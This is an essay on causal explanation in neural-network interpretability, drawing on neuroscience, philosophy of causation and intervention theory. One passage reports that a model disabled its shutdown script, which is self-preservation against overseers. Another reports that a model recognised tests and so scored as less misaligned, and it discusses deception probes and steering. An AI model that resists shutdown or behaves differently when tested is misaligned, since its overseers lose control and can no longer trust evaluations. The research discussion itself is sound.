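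However, there can be more than one reasonable place to draw the boundary of the system being studied. Suppose a model writes a search query, reads the results and then answers a question. A researcher who edits the model while it writes the query can either replay the original search results as a fixed input or rerun the search with the new query. The edit may change the answer in only one of these cases. Ayonrinde and Jaburi warn that explaining the model alone may not be enough when the system around it is complex.

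So only one argument from physics applies fully to networks, namely that the whole state is enough to determine what comes next. People can therefore agree about every number in a run and still disagree about what explains its output.

### The path as the explanation

A popular view in neuroscience is that a network's path through its states is itself the explanation of what it computes. *Data-driven reduced modeling of neural dynamics* treats individual neurons as degrees of freedom of a dynamical system, and a computation as the way this system evolves under its inputs. Nobody can understand a path through thousands of dimensions by looking at it, so researchers look for a few dimensions that capture most of it. A recording of N neurons at T moments is a table with T rows and N columns. Dimension reduction replaces the N columns with d columns, where d is much smaller than N and each new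 column is a pattern of activity that many neurons share.

*Strong and weak principles of neural dimension reduction* (Humphries, 2020) distinguishes two views of the smaller table, which describes neural activity in d dimensions. According to the weak principle, it is a convenient summary. According to the strong principle, the brain circuit really is a d-dimensional system, and it has many more neurons than dimensions because neurons are fragile and their connections unreliable. At its most extreme, the strong principle implies that a neuron that fires just before a mouse turns left merely contributes the most to the path that means "left", and is not itself tuned to turning left.

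Counting dimensions does not decide between the two. In one recording of about 10,000 neurons in the visual cortex of mice, 128 shared patterns accounted for about 86 percent of the variance. The researchers who recorded them took this as evidence of a high-dimensional signal. Humphries points out that 128 is roughly 1 percent of the possible dimensions, so one could just as well call the signal low-dimensional. The number also depends on the analysis. It tends to rise when researchers use shorter time steps, and a method that looks only for flat surfaces will overestimate it if the path lies on a curved surface.

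Experiments that do more than summarise a recording give better evidence. In one, monkeys moved a cursor using the activity of about 90 recorded units in the motor cortex, which varied along about 10 dimensions on average. The researchers then changed the rule that translated activity into movement. As the strong principle predicts, the monkeys relearned the task faster and controlled the cursor more accurately when the new rule used directions inside the low-dimensional space than when it used directions outside it. As evidence against that principle, a survey of the mouse cortex found 117 classes of neuron, while models can reproduce low-dimensional dynamics without such variety. Humphries suggests that both principles operate in the brain.

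For artificial networks, explanations of this kind work best when the network applies the same function repeatedly. *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task* examined such a network, trained to judge which of two items comes first in a hidden order from A to G. The items were presented with a delay between them. The researchers plotted the network's paths for all 42 possible pairs. After the first item, the network moved to one of a row of states arranged by rank, and during the delay the paths oscillated. The researchers also found fixed points, which are states that the function leaves unchanged. Two of them attracted nearby states, while a third was unstable in one direction. This description covers every trial without referring to individual neurons.

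A transformer applies a different function at each layer, so a state that one layer leaves unchanged may be changed by the next. A transformer's parts are also reliable, which removes the main reason to expect many neurons to carry out a low-dimensional computation. The strong principle might still be true of transformers, but the evidence from brains is weak support for that.

Van Bree (2023), in *A Critical Perspective on Neural Mechanisms in Cognitive Neuroscience*, warns against stopping at the weak principle. The pointer on a speedometer predicts a car's speed very accurately, but someone who knows only the pointer does not understand how the car drives. Van Bree would ask what would happen if things had been different, and would preferably answer by intervening. The strong principle passes this test only if pushing the state along the chosen dimensions changes behaviour as expected,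 while pushing it in other directions has little effect. On this reading, the strong principle is a causal claim about a small set of variables. Similarly, Hölken (2024), in *Causal Explanations in Neuroscience*, prefers processes that continuously shape one another to mechanisms whose components have narrowly defined functions, but he presents both as causal explanations.

### A derivation instead of a cause

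Buijsman (2026), in *Machine Learning Models as Mathematics*, holds that a network strictly speaking contains no causes, because it is an abstract mathematical object. The chips that run it do contain causes, but the same network can run on many machines, and a faulty chip that produces a wrong answer does not change what the network computes. On this view, explaining an output is more like explaining why 2 × (3 + 1) is 8 than why a window broke.

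Some facts about networks do have explanations of this kind. Buijsman discusses a theorem about fairness. Suppose that a network tries to predict who carries a disease, and that a fraction b of some group are carriers. If the network flags a fraction t of the carriers and a fraction f of the non-carriers, the share of the whole group that it flags is

tb + f(1 − b) = f + (t − f)b.

If t and f are the same for women and men but b is not, the network must flag the two groups at different rates, unless t equals f, in which case its predictions are useless. With t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, it flags 45 percent of a group in which half are carriers and 24 percent of a group in which a fifth are. No feature is responsible for this difference in the sense that removing it would make all three rates equal across the groups and leave a useful test. The trade-off follows from algebra, so an experiment on the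 network's internals would add nothing to the explanation.

Questions about single outputs, by contrast, are usually about what would have happened if some internal value had been different. This is awkward to suppose about a mathematical object, as 2 + 2 could not have been 5. Buijsman draws on a theory that judges such suppositions by comparing impossible worlds. Pearl's method seems simpler, because replacing one of a network's equations with a number just gives another function, which is not impossible.

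Avoiding the word "cause" also makes it harder to explain why outputs depend on inputs and not the reverse. Software can find the smallest change to an input that would produce a desired output, such as a change to a loan application that would get it approved. Given a precise measure of "smallest", we can say what the input would have been if the output had been different. Buijsman restores the direction by appealing to the order of execution, since changing the output during a run does not change the input. But that order belongs to the implementations, and he agrees that those contain causes. His position is coherent but changes little in practice, since he keeps most of Woodward's interventionist theory and only replaces causation with a more general kind of dependence. Someone testing the Texas feature would run the same experiments and accept the same results as evidence.

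### Whatever description proves useful

Others care less about what kind of explanation they have than about what people can do with it. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes how a team at Google DeepMind moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. The team now judges its work by results on "proxy tasks", measurable problems that stand in for a larger safety goal.

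The team's main example is Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0 percent, because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition, the rate rose to about 8 percent. They had derived the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little else about the model's internals. Nanda (2025) used the same case in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, to argue for simple methods, since steering had worked better than more complex techniques.

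This is a good reason not to demand a complete explanation before acting, but causal claims are still necessary. The 8 percent figure is evidence of how the model behaves without suspecting a test only if subtracting the direction changed its behaviour by reducing that suspicion. If the edit also made the model worse at following rules, the figure would need a different interpretation. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* identifies such side effects as a core difficulty, and includes predicting the outcome of an intervention among its proxy tasks.

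Another of the team's investigations did not use the network's internals. While working through maths problems, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro learned that it would soon be shut down, and it sometimes disabled the script that would do this. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown took priority. The researchers tested this hypothesis by stating in the prompt that the shutdown came first, and *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the model then always complied. Even this deliberately minimal explanation was therefore causal, although the cause was an ambiguity in the instructions rather than an internal feature.

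Usefulness on a task can also mislead. The team's example is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark full of admissions but fail against a model that deceives strategically. *The pragmatic interpretability trap* criticizes the broader practice of using interpretability tools while judging success by a chosen downstream measure. Such a measure may not distinguish between two accounts of a network that perform equally well on the current task but make opposite predictions about a later one, even though only one of them can be right about what the output depends on.

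### Red, scarlet and the full activation vector

Most interpretability experiments are based on the view that a cause is something that makes a difference to the output. By itself, this view allows too many causes, because a feature and the full state that contains it both make a difference.

The philosopher Stephen Yablo introduced a way of choosing between such candidates in 1992. A pigeon called Sophie has learned to peck only at red targets, and she pecks at a scarlet one. Did she peck because it was red or because it was scarlet? *Proportionality* (2021) explains that Yablo considered red at least the better answer, and in this case the only true one. "Scarlet" is too specific, because she would also have pecked at crimson. "Coloured" is too general, because she ignores green. A cause is proportional to its effect when it includes only what makes the difference, and all of it. If Sophie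 had learned to peck only at scarlet, scarlet would be the proportional cause, so the answer depends on how she behaves and an experiment can find it.

A huge number of activation vectors lead to "Austin", including those from reworded versions of the question. Citing the full vector as the cause is like citing scarlet instead of red, because it wrongly suggests that any other vector would have led to a different answer. The Texas feature may correspond to red. It is a proportional cause if the answer stays "Austin" while the feature is strong, whichever Texan city the prompt names, and changes to "Sacramento" when the California feature replaces it.

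Experiments with brain–computer interfaces show how much of a state can be irrelevant to the output. *Constraints on neural redundancy* describes a cursor that neurons move according to a rule the experimenters chose. If two neurons have activities n₁ and n₂, and the cursor's speed is n₁ + n₂, then activities of 3 and 1 have the same effect as activities of 1 and 3. The sum is the output-potent part of the state. The difference, n₁ − n₂, is the output-null part, which can change without affecting the cursor's speed.

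The last step of a language model allows a similar division. Let h be the final list of numbers at the last position, after any rescaling, and let w_A and w_D be the weights that turn it into scores for "Austin" and "Dallas". In the standard design,

log [P(Austin) / P(Dallas)] = (w_A − w_D) · h.

The right side measures how far h extends along one direction. The other 3,999 of the 4,000 dimensions don't affect how "Austin" compares with "Dallas", though they may greatly affect how "Austin" compares with "Houston". So what counts as proportional depends on the contrast. If the effect to be explained is the exact probability of every token, nearly every direction matters and the full vector is no longer too specific.

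*Going Against the Grain of Proportionality* raises a difficulty for the idea, using the example of a dial with more positions than it needs to turn a light bulb on and off. Whoever controls the dial still controls the bulb completely. By the same reasoning, the full vector gives at least as much control over the output as any feature. If proportionality only measures control, it gives no reason to favour red over scarlet.

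Woodward (2018), in *Explanatory Autonomy*, reformulated proportionality to avoid problems of earlier versions and added the notion of conditional irrelevance. Applied to a network, the idea is roughly this. Let s be the strength of a feature, r everything else in the state, and Y(s, r) the output that results from setting both. The rest of the state is irrelevant given the feature if

Y(s, r) = Y(s, r′) for every r and r′ under consideration.

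Few features could meet this condition for all the rest of the state. *Autonomy generalised* extends the idea to partial cases, where higher-level facts make some lower-level details irrelevant but not others. In the Dallas question, for example, once the Texas feature is strong, it may no longer matter whether the prompt mentioned Dallas or Houston, but it still matters whether the prompt asked for the capital or the governor. If a researcher states which details the feature is supposed to make irrelevant, a single counterexample can refute the claim.

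### The exclusion objection

There is an older argument that the feature causes nothing. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's principle that for any single event "there can be no more than a single sufficient cause", except in cases of overdetermination, such as two bullets that would each have been fatal. Kim asked whether a pain can cause someone to wince if a brain state is already enough to cause the wince. The argument is at least as strong for a network, because the output can be calculated from the full state alone. If h(12) is enough to produce "Austin", the argument implies that the Texas feature has nothing left to cause.

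The principle needs some restriction before it applies. Otherwise, a 30-layer network would have many competing causes for every answer, since h(12), h(13) and every later state are each sufficient for the output. These states do not compete, because each produces the next. The feature does not compete with the full state either, because it is an aspect of that state, in the simplest case a weighted sum of the state's numbers.

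Woodward (2011), in *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, argues that the standard exclusion arguments rest on mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. Suppose a lift's alarm sounds when the passengers together weigh more than 600 kilograms. Someone might argue that the total weight has no effect because the individual weights are enough to set off the alarm. Testing this would mean changing the total while keeping every passenger's weight the same. That is impossible, so the test can't show that the total has no effect. In the same way, nobody can change a feature's strength while keeping every number in the state the same.

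The test can separate the effect of the total from that of the individual weights, even though changing the total means changing at least one weight, if there are several ways to make the change. For example, a researcher can add 50 kilograms to one passenger, then to another instead. If the alarm responds only to the total, it will respond the same way both times. A researcher can likewise set the Texas feature to the same strength in many different prompts and check whether the answers agree. If they don't, something else in the state also affects the answer. The serious alternative to a feature as the cause is therefore another part of the same state, and what the parts are depends on the coordinates researchers choose to describe that state.

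### Dividing the credit between two states

*What caused what?* (Albantakis, Marshall and colleagues, 2017) proposes a calculation that considers every part of a state as a possible cause. Its example is AlphaGo, the network that beat human champions at Go. Engineers can record all its weights and states without finding out which part of the pattern on the board caused a particular move.

The method is easiest to follow with logic gates, which take inputs of 0 or 1 and output 0 or 1. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are. Suppose that inputs A and B are both 1 and the output is 1. The record is then identical for both gates. Albantakis and colleagues score a candidate cause x of an output y by the cause ratio

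ρ(x, y) = log₂ [π(x | y) / π(x)].

Here π(x) is the probability of x when every combination of inputs is equally likely, and π(x | y) is its probability given the output. The base-2 logarithm of their ratio measures, in bits, how much the output reveals about the candidate. For the OR gate, three of the four combinations produce a 1, and A is 1 in two of those three. The probability that A is 1 rises from 1/2 to 2/3, which gives log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. For the AND gate, only one combination produces a 1, so the probability that both inputs are 1 rises from 1/4 to 1, which gives 2 bits.

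The highest score identifies the cause, and if a smaller set of inputs scores as well as a larger one that contains it, the smaller set wins. An XNOR gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs are equal, gives a third result:

| Gate | Score of A = 1 | Score of A = 1 and B = 1 together | Cause of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0.415 bits | 0.415 bits | Either A or B, undetermined |
| AND | 1 bit | 2 bits | A and B together |
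| XNOR | 0 bits | 1 bit | A and B together |

All three gates started in the same state and ended in the same state, but the causes differ because the gates would have responded differently to inputs they did not receive. A causal claim adds this kind of information to the record of a path. The functions f_l already contain it, since they determine what every possible state would lead to. The causal claim selects a small part of it and applies it to one run.

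The verdict on the OR gate is debatable. If lightning strikes a dry forest just as someone drops a match, and either would have started the fire, many philosophers count both as causes. Albantakis and colleagues allow an event only one cause, much as Kim did, so they have to say that either the lightning or the match is the cause, but nothing determines which. They soften this by scoring effects separately. Each input raises the probability of the output from 3/4 to 1, so the fire is an effect of the lightning and also of the match.

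The scores also depend on what the researcher treats as background. For example, a gate with four inputs outputs 1 if at least three of them are 1. If A, B and C are 1 and D is 0, the cause of the output is A, B and C together. Their score is about 1.7 bits if D could have been either value, but 3 bits if D is fixed at 0, like a voter who always votes no. Albantakis and colleagues regard this as a strength, since the three yes votes matter more when the fourth is certain to be no.

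Nobody could apply the calculation directly to a transformer, because it examines every subset of the state, and a state of only 300 numbers has more subsets than there are atoms in the observable universe. Researchers would have to choose a few candidate features in advance, which the method was meant to avoid. The calculation also gives every combination of values equal weight. Most combinations of 80,000 activations correspond to no text, so a feature's score could depend mainly on states that the network never reaches. Equal weighting makes sense for a gate, which may well receive all four combinations of its inputs.

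## What counts as an intervention, and how a causal claim can fail a test

Pearl's answer to Russell and Woodward's answer to Kim both depend on interventions, but not every way of changing something reveals what it causes. A low barometer reading often comes before a storm. If an experimenter sets the needle by hand but always matches it to the air pressure, low readings will still come before storms, even though the needle has no effect on the weather. Similarly, patients given a drug that has no effect of its own may recover faster because they expect to.

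Both examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. They are counterexamples to the philosophers Peter Menzies and Huw Price's 1993 theory that A causes B if bringing about A would be an effective way for a free agent to bring about B. The experimenter and the doctors all acted freely, so a free action is not necessarily a good test. Whether it is depends on how the action is connected to everything else that affects the outcome.

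### Four conditions

Woodward's theory spells out those connections. Suppose someone wants to know whether X causes Y and uses an action I to find out. The action is an intervention on X if it meets four conditions:

1. I changes X.
2. I takes full control of X, which stops depending on whatever normally sets it.
3. I affects Y only through X.
4. I is statistically independent of any other cause of Y that acts by a route avoiding X.

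The drug trial fails the third condition because being given a pill affects recovery through the patient's expectations. The barometer experiment fails the fourth because the experimenter's choices depend on the air pressure, which causes storms.

Overwriting a single activation in a neural network meets all four conditions. Suppose a researcher sets one number in layer 12 to zero and reruns the prompt. Anyone can read the new value, and it is zero whatever the prompt is. No other number in the layer changes, so the edit can affect the output only through this one. The prompt and the weights are the same in both runs. The researcher can confirm all of this from the code.

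Edits to a feature are harder to judge. Let v be a direction of length 1, so that the feature's strength in state h is v · h. Steering adds αv and so raises the strength by α. That meets the first condition but not the second, because the strength still depends on the prompt. With α = 5, strengths of 1 and 3 on two different prompts become 6 and 8. To take full control, the researcher can replace h with

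h + (c − v · h)v,

which gives the feature strength c on every prompt. Steering can still be informative, but a result about adding 5 is not a result about setting the strength to 5.

The third condition causes the most trouble. Moving the state along v also changes its strength along every direction that is not at right angles to v. If w is another direction of length 1 and v · w = 0.2, adding 10v raises the strength along w by 2. If w also affects the output, the edit can change the output through w as well. This breaks the condition if the researcher treats w as a separate variable. Transformers also rescale the state before most computations, so adding a long vector shrinks the rest of the state. The condition allows this effect because it goes through the edited strength, even though the shrinking is unrelated to what the feature represents.

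The fourth condition holds automatically when researchers run every prompt both with and without the edit. It fails if they add a refusal direction to harmful prompts and compare them with unedited harmless ones, because the network would refuse more of the harmful prompts even without the edit.

All four conditions rely on the notion of a cause, and critics have long complained that theories of this kind are circular. Woodward accepts that his account does not reduce causation to anything else, but maintains that it can still clarify what causal claims mean. That seems right, but the circularity still matters in practice, because people can test one causal claim only if they already know others, such as whether a pill works through expectations. Cartwright reached a similar conclusion about inferring causes from probabilities.

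In Millière and Buckner's short version of Woodward's idea, X is a direct cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all other variables stay fixed. Whether X is a direct cause therefore depends on which variables are listed. If the list includes the whole state after layer 13, holding that state fixed prevents any change at layer 12 from affecting the output. A claim that requires only "some possible intervention" is also very hard to refute, because a defender can always propose another edit, so a claim has to name the intervention if it is to be testable.

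### Stating a claim so that it can fail

Joshi and colleagues use refusal to illustrate the three kinds of question on Pearl's ladder:

| Kind of question | Applied to refusal | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do certain activations predict whether the network refuses? | Ordinary runs with different activations |
| Intervention | Does changing those activations change how often it refuses? | Refusal rates with and without an edit |
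| Counterfactual | On this prompt, where the network gave harmful help, what change would have made it refuse? | What happened and what would have happened in the same case |

Two invented networks show how observation and intervention can give different answers. Each receives 1,000 prompts, half of them harmful, and each has a feature that is either on or off. In the first network, a harmful prompt turns the feature on and also causes a refusal by a separate route, so the feature predicts refusal perfectly. But the network refuses only the 500 harmful prompts whether a researcher forces the feature on or off for every prompt.

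The second network also refuses the 500 harmful prompts when the feature is off, but it refuses the 500 harmless ones instead when the feature is on. The refusal rate is 50 percent either way, just as in the first network, so a study that reports only average rates would find no effect in either. Comparing the two runs of each prompt would show that the feature reverses every answer in the second network.

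Joshi and colleagues recommend that researchers specify three things when they make a causal claim. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question, such as the change in the refusal rate over a given set of prompts. The intervention class is the set of manipulations the claim is about. The equivalence class is the set of hypotheses that the evidence cannot distinguish from one another.

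They explain the last of these with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet does. Researchers can face a similar problem when they label a feature. If every honest text in a dataset is also formal and every dishonest one is casual, a feature that separates the two groups might represent honesty or formality. A few formal but dishonest texts would help researchers tell which it represents, while more texts of the same kind would not.

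The first two requirements are easy to meet and rule out a lot of vagueness. The third is harder to meet in full, because nobody can list every hypothesis that fits the evidence. Naming the most plausible rival still helps other researchers decide what to test next.

### Can anyone check a counterfactual?

According to Joshi and colleagues, counterfactual claims about language models "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They consider a network that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and ask what it would have answered if its layer-5 activations had been the ones it has for "The Colosseum is in".

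They follow Pearl's three-step procedure. Abduction uses what actually happened to infer the background factors in this particular case. Action changes the variable in question. Prediction works out the result with the same background factors. They argue that activation patching carries out only the action step, because abduction and prediction need a causal model of how the hidden factors interact.

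In a network, however, a researcher can record all the background factors: the prompt, the weights and any random numbers used for sampling. Abduction then means looking them up, and prediction means running the remaining layers. The network's own program is the causal model that Joshi and colleagues ask for, so a researcher can determine what a fully specified edit does on a single prompt by rerunning the network.

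In the Eiffel Tower example, the result is certain in advance if the two prompts have the same number of tokens and the researcher replaces the activations at every position. The network is then in exactly the state it reaches for the Colosseum, so everything that follows must also be the same. The counterfactual is easy to verify, but it reveals little about how the network finds a city.

It is more interesting to ask what the network would have answered if it had represented the Eiffel Tower as being in Italy. A researcher could replace a direction for France with one for Italy, "Paris" with "Rome", or the tower with the Colosseum, and could do so in many different layers. Rerunning the network can't show which of these edits the question refers to, just as it can't show which edit "the same run without the Texas feature" refers to. This part of the objection still holds, and it applies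 equally to claims about averages over many prompts.

### Omar and Sofia

*What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) uses a dialogue to show that the same gap between words and edits affects causal models in general. In the dialogue, Omar has measured two quantities, A and B. Both average 0. Their variances (how widely each spreads) are 1 for A and 2 for B, and their covariance (how much they vary together) is 1. Omar is confident that nothing unmeasured affects both, and he wants to know whether A causes B or B causes A.

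His data cannot decide. Write N(m, s) for the bell-shaped normal distribution with average m and variance s. Two models fit equally well:

- A causes B: A follows N(0, 1), and B then follows N(A, 1).
- B causes A: B follows N(0, 2), and A then follows N(B/2, 1/2).

The models imply different distributions for A if Omar sets B to 5. A should still follow N(0, 1) if A causes B, but N(2.5, 0.5) if B causes A.

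Sofia is sure that A causes B, and she suggests this experiment. On Omar's first attempt, B has a mean of 0 and a variance of 7, and Sofia points out that he was supposed to set B to 5. On his second attempt, B is always 5, but A is always 1, which is not what she predicted. Sofia tells him that he has also intervened on A. On his third attempt, B is always 5 and A follows N(0, 1), and Sofia says she was right.

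Her first complaint is fair, because Omar had not set B to 5. Her second makes the experiment worthless, because she will accept that he has intervened on B alone only if A keeps its old distribution, which is what she predicted. Suppose B does cause A. Omar sets B to 5, A moves to around 2.5, and Sofia says again that he must have disturbed A. If he keeps trying until he finds something that fixes B and happens to leave A's distribution unchanged, she will count that as a success. Her prediction has become a tautology, that A has not changed if B is 5 and A has not changed.

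### A test that no model can fail

To locate the mistake, Jørgensen and colleagues distinguish actions, which people perform in the world, from interventions, which are operations on a mathematical model. The model consists of variables, arrows between them, and a rule for each variable that gives its probabilities based on the values of its direct causes. An intervention replaces the rules for some variables and leaves the others unchanged.

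What they call an interpretation connects the two by specifying which actions count as which interventions. People usually leave this unstated, though it is rarely obvious. For instance, "performing cataract surgery" covers operations by different surgeons, with different equipment, at different times of day. A model is valid under an interpretation if its predictions are correct for every action that counts as one of its interventions.

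The natural interpretation, which Sofia uses, copies the mathematical definition. An action counts as an intervention on B if it gives B the required values, leaves the rules for all other variables unchanged, and creates no dependencies that the arrows rule out. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under this interpretation, an action counts as a given intervention exactly when its result matches the model's prediction. Every model that fits the original observations is therefore valid, including both of Omar's, and no experiment can refute any of them.

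They also prove that the problem is hard to avoid. Here are four things that one might reasonably want from an interpretation:

- D1: If an action has exactly the result that the model predicts for an intervention, it counts as that intervention.
- D2: An action does not count as two interventions for which the model predicts different results.
- D3: Whether an action counts as an intervention does not depend on which other interventions are under consideration.
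- D4: An action that creates dependencies the model's arrows rule out does not count as any intervention.

Any interpretation that satisfies all four is the circular one, at least for actions that change the distribution of the variables. Suppose an action counts as an intervention d. By D4, its result is compatible with the model's arrows, so the model contains an intervention b that predicts this result exactly, if necessary by replacing the rule for every variable at once. If we add b to the interventions under consideration, the action counts as b by D1 and still counts as d by D3. By D2, b and d must then predict the same result, so the action could count as d only if the prediction for d was correct.

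Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that there may be no fact of the matter in a dispute like the one between Omar and Sofia. That seems too pessimistic if someone can look at what Omar did. If his apparatus had a separate lever attached to A, Sofia's complaint was justified whatever the measurements showed, because Woodward's third condition is about such levers, not the resulting distributions. But people can also disagree about how an apparatus works, and settling that may need another experiment that raises the same difficulty. Jørgensen and colleagues acknowledge that protocols and background knowledge usually settle such arguments in established sciences. They doubt that much of this agreement exists for variables that a computer has learned, or when a language model plays Sofia's role, proposing experiments for a human scientist and judging the results.

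### Two ways to let a model fail

Avoiding this problem requires giving up at least one of the four requirements. One option is to give up D1 and count only perfect interventions, which cut a variable off from its usual causes, as Woodward's second condition demands. Each variable the intervention leaves alone must still depend on its direct causes or, if it has none in the model, keep its old distribution. Sofia can then no longer explain away an awkward result by saying that Omar partly altered some other rule.

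The other option is to give up D2. Roughly, an action then counts as a given intervention on B if it makes B behave as that intervention requires, and differently from how B's old rule would have made it behave, even if the action also changes other variables. Any side effects that the model fails to predict then count against the model.

Omar's second attempt, when B was always 5 and A was always 1, counts differently under the two options. Under the second option, he did intervene on B, so the result refutes Sofia's model. Under the first, he intervened on both variables because the distribution of A changed too, so her complaint is correct. Her prediction about setting B to 5 can never fail under the first option, although her predictions about shifts in A can.

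Jørgensen and colleagues also show a refutation under the first option, using an old example about cholesterol. Total cholesterol is here the sum of two kinds, LDL and HDL. In their simplified version, both follow N(0, 1), and a score for heart disease follows N(2 × LDL − HDL, 1), so LDL is harmful and HDL is protective. A researcher who measures only total cholesterol, TC, and heart disease, HD, might propose that the first causes the second:

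TC follows N(0, 2), and HD then follows N(TC/2, 11/2).

This fits the observations perfectly. The covariance of TC and HD is 2 − 1 = 1, and dividing it by the variance of TC, which is 2, gives the slope of 1/2. The variance of HD is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, of which TC accounts for 1/2, leaving 11/2. The model therefore predicts that raising average total cholesterol by 1 raises the average heart disease score by 0.5. What actually happens depends on how someone raises it:

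| Action | Change in average total cholesterol | Predicted change in heart disease | Actual change in heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise LDL by 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Raise HDL by 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Raise each by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If only perfect interventions count, raising LDL by 1 is an intervention on total cholesterol, because it gives total cholesterol the required distribution, N(1, 2), and heart disease still depends on it. The model predicts 0.5, but the result is 2, so the model is wrong. Measurements of total cholesterol and heart disease are enough to show this, even if nobody knows about LDL and HDL. Under the circular interpretation, only raising LDL and HDL equally counts as changing total cholesterol alone. The other two actions count as interfering with heart disease as well, so their results don't refute the model.

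Reversing the arrow does not help. If heart disease caused total cholesterol, raising the average score by 1 should raise average total cholesterol by 1/6. But raising LDL by 0.5 raises the score by 1 and total cholesterol by 0.5. Under the option that gives up D2, this result also refutes the reversed model. The mistake is treating total cholesterol as a single variable, since its two parts have opposite effects.

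Both options can also be too strict. Suppose researchers pay volunteers to smoke a pack of cigarettes over a week, and some of the volunteers take up exercise to compensate. It would be odd to conclude from their healthy hearts that a model of the effects of smoking is wrong. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore consider counting only the simplest action that brings about the required change, which excludes smoking combined with exercise.

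This requires a definition of "simplest". In their example, a figure can move to any of three positions on the left, two of which bring a reward and one a penalty. A causal model predicts that going left will bring a reward two times out of three. If the simplest way to go left is to pick one of the positions at random, the prediction is correct. If the simplest way is to take the fewest steps, the figure always goes to the nearest position, which brings the penalty, and the prediction is wrong. The measure of simplicity has to come from outside the causal model, or the circularity returns.

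### Raw activations and the deception feature

In an appendix, Jørgensen and colleagues apply their argument to causal abstraction, the study of when a simple causal model correctly summarises a more detailed one. The usual definitions match interventions in the simple model with interventions in the detailed one. Checking whether someone has intervened in the simple model therefore means checking whether they have performed a matching intervention in the detailed model. But the same question then arises about the detailed model, and answering it seems to require a still more detailed one, and so on forever.

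They make an exception for neural networks. Engineers build a network as a causal model whose arrows are its connections, so it seems clear what counts as an intervention on a neuron's activation, and the regress can stop there. Even the circular interpretation is harmless at this level, because people already know from the program which of the many models that fit the data is right.

The exception does not cover everything one can compute from the activations. In one of their examples, a variable X takes the values 1 to 4 with equal probability, and a simpler model replaces it with two binary digits. The first digit is 1 if X is 3 or 4, and the second is 1 if X is 2 or 4. The digits behave like two independent coin tosses, and the simpler model meets a standard definition of abstraction. But setting X to 1 makes both digits 0. If this counts as setting the second digit to 0, the simpler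 model wrongly predicts that the first is still equally likely to be 0 or 1.

A summary can also improve on the detailed model. In another of their examples, an outcome depends on the sum of two variables, apart from random noise, and people can change the two separately or together. If side effects count against a model, the detailed model fails, because changing both variables also counts as changing just one of them. A model that contains only the sum makes correct predictions. The sum works because it makes no difference which part someone changes, which is also true of the total weight of the passengers in the lift but not of total cholesterol.

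Changing a feature in a network might not have a single, well-defined effect. Suppose a probe measures deception as the sum of two activations, p + q, while the network's tendency to lie increases with 2p − q. Adding 1 to either activation raises the probe's reading by 1, but adding it to p makes lies more likely and adding it to q makes them less likely. "Add 1 to p in layer 20" describes exactly one edit, while "raise the deception feature by 1" describes infinitely many that do not all have the same effect.

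A researcher who wants to turn deception off could remove the probe's direction, patch in activations from an honest answer, or subtract a steering vector. All three might lower the probe's reading. Suppose only subtracting the steering vector reduces lying. A researcher who concludes that the other two edits missed the real deception feature is reasoning as Sofia does. Jørgensen and colleagues raise the same worry about using training to change a model's honesty. Developers could train with human feedback or a written set of principles, and people have no shared intuition about whether these are the same intervention.

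The claim becomes testable if the researcher decides beforehand which edits count. For example, the prediction might be that setting the strength of direction v in layer 20 to its average over honest answers will at least halve the number of false statements on 300 new prompts, without reducing accuracy on unrelated questions. This specifies the intervention and the effect to be estimated. The prediction fails if false statements fall by less than half or if accuracy drops. The test can't show whether v represents deception or something else, such as fiction, unless the prompts include harmless stories as well as lies.

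Researchers can still try as many edits as they like on one set of prompts, as long as they choose one before moving to another set. If that edit fails, they can propose a better one, but this replaces their original claim with a new one. Jørgensen and colleagues point out that a failed prediction alone cannot show whether the causal model or the interpretation was wrong. Choosing the interpretation before the test at least prevents anyone from blaming it only when they dislike the results.

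A successful test of this kind would show that the edit reliably reduces false statements. Joshi and colleagues call this instrumental adequacy and distinguish it from ontological faithfulness, which requires the feature to correspond to something the network actually computes with. The kind of test that worked for the lift would give better evidence of ontological faithfulness. It would use several different edits, all chosen in advance as ways of setting the feature to the same value. If the edits have different effects, the deception feature may be like total cholesterol, which anyone can measure but has no single effect.

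## How the choice of variables changes what counts as a cause

Suppose a network's state is two numbers, h₁ and h₂, and its output is y = h₁ + h₂. On the current input both numbers are 1, so the output is 2. If a researcher sets h₁ to 0 and leaves h₂ alone, the output falls to 1. But the researcher could also describe the state using h₁ and the sum s = h₁ + h₂, since those two numbers determine it too. Setting h₁ to 0 while leaving s at 2 changes h₂ to 2, and the output is still 2.

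So h₁ affects the output under one description but not the other, even though it is the same number in both. Its effect is undefined until we specify which other variables are held fixed.

If h₁ is a neuron, the first answer seems more natural, because the program stores h₁ and h₂ separately and a researcher can overwrite either one without changing the other. That reason doesn't apply when the variable is a direction v, because many different edits change its strength, v · h, by the same amount, as with the deception probe. Adding any vector u with v · u = 1 raises v · h by 1. When v has length 1, researchers usually pick u = v, which leaves the part of h at right angles to v unchanged.

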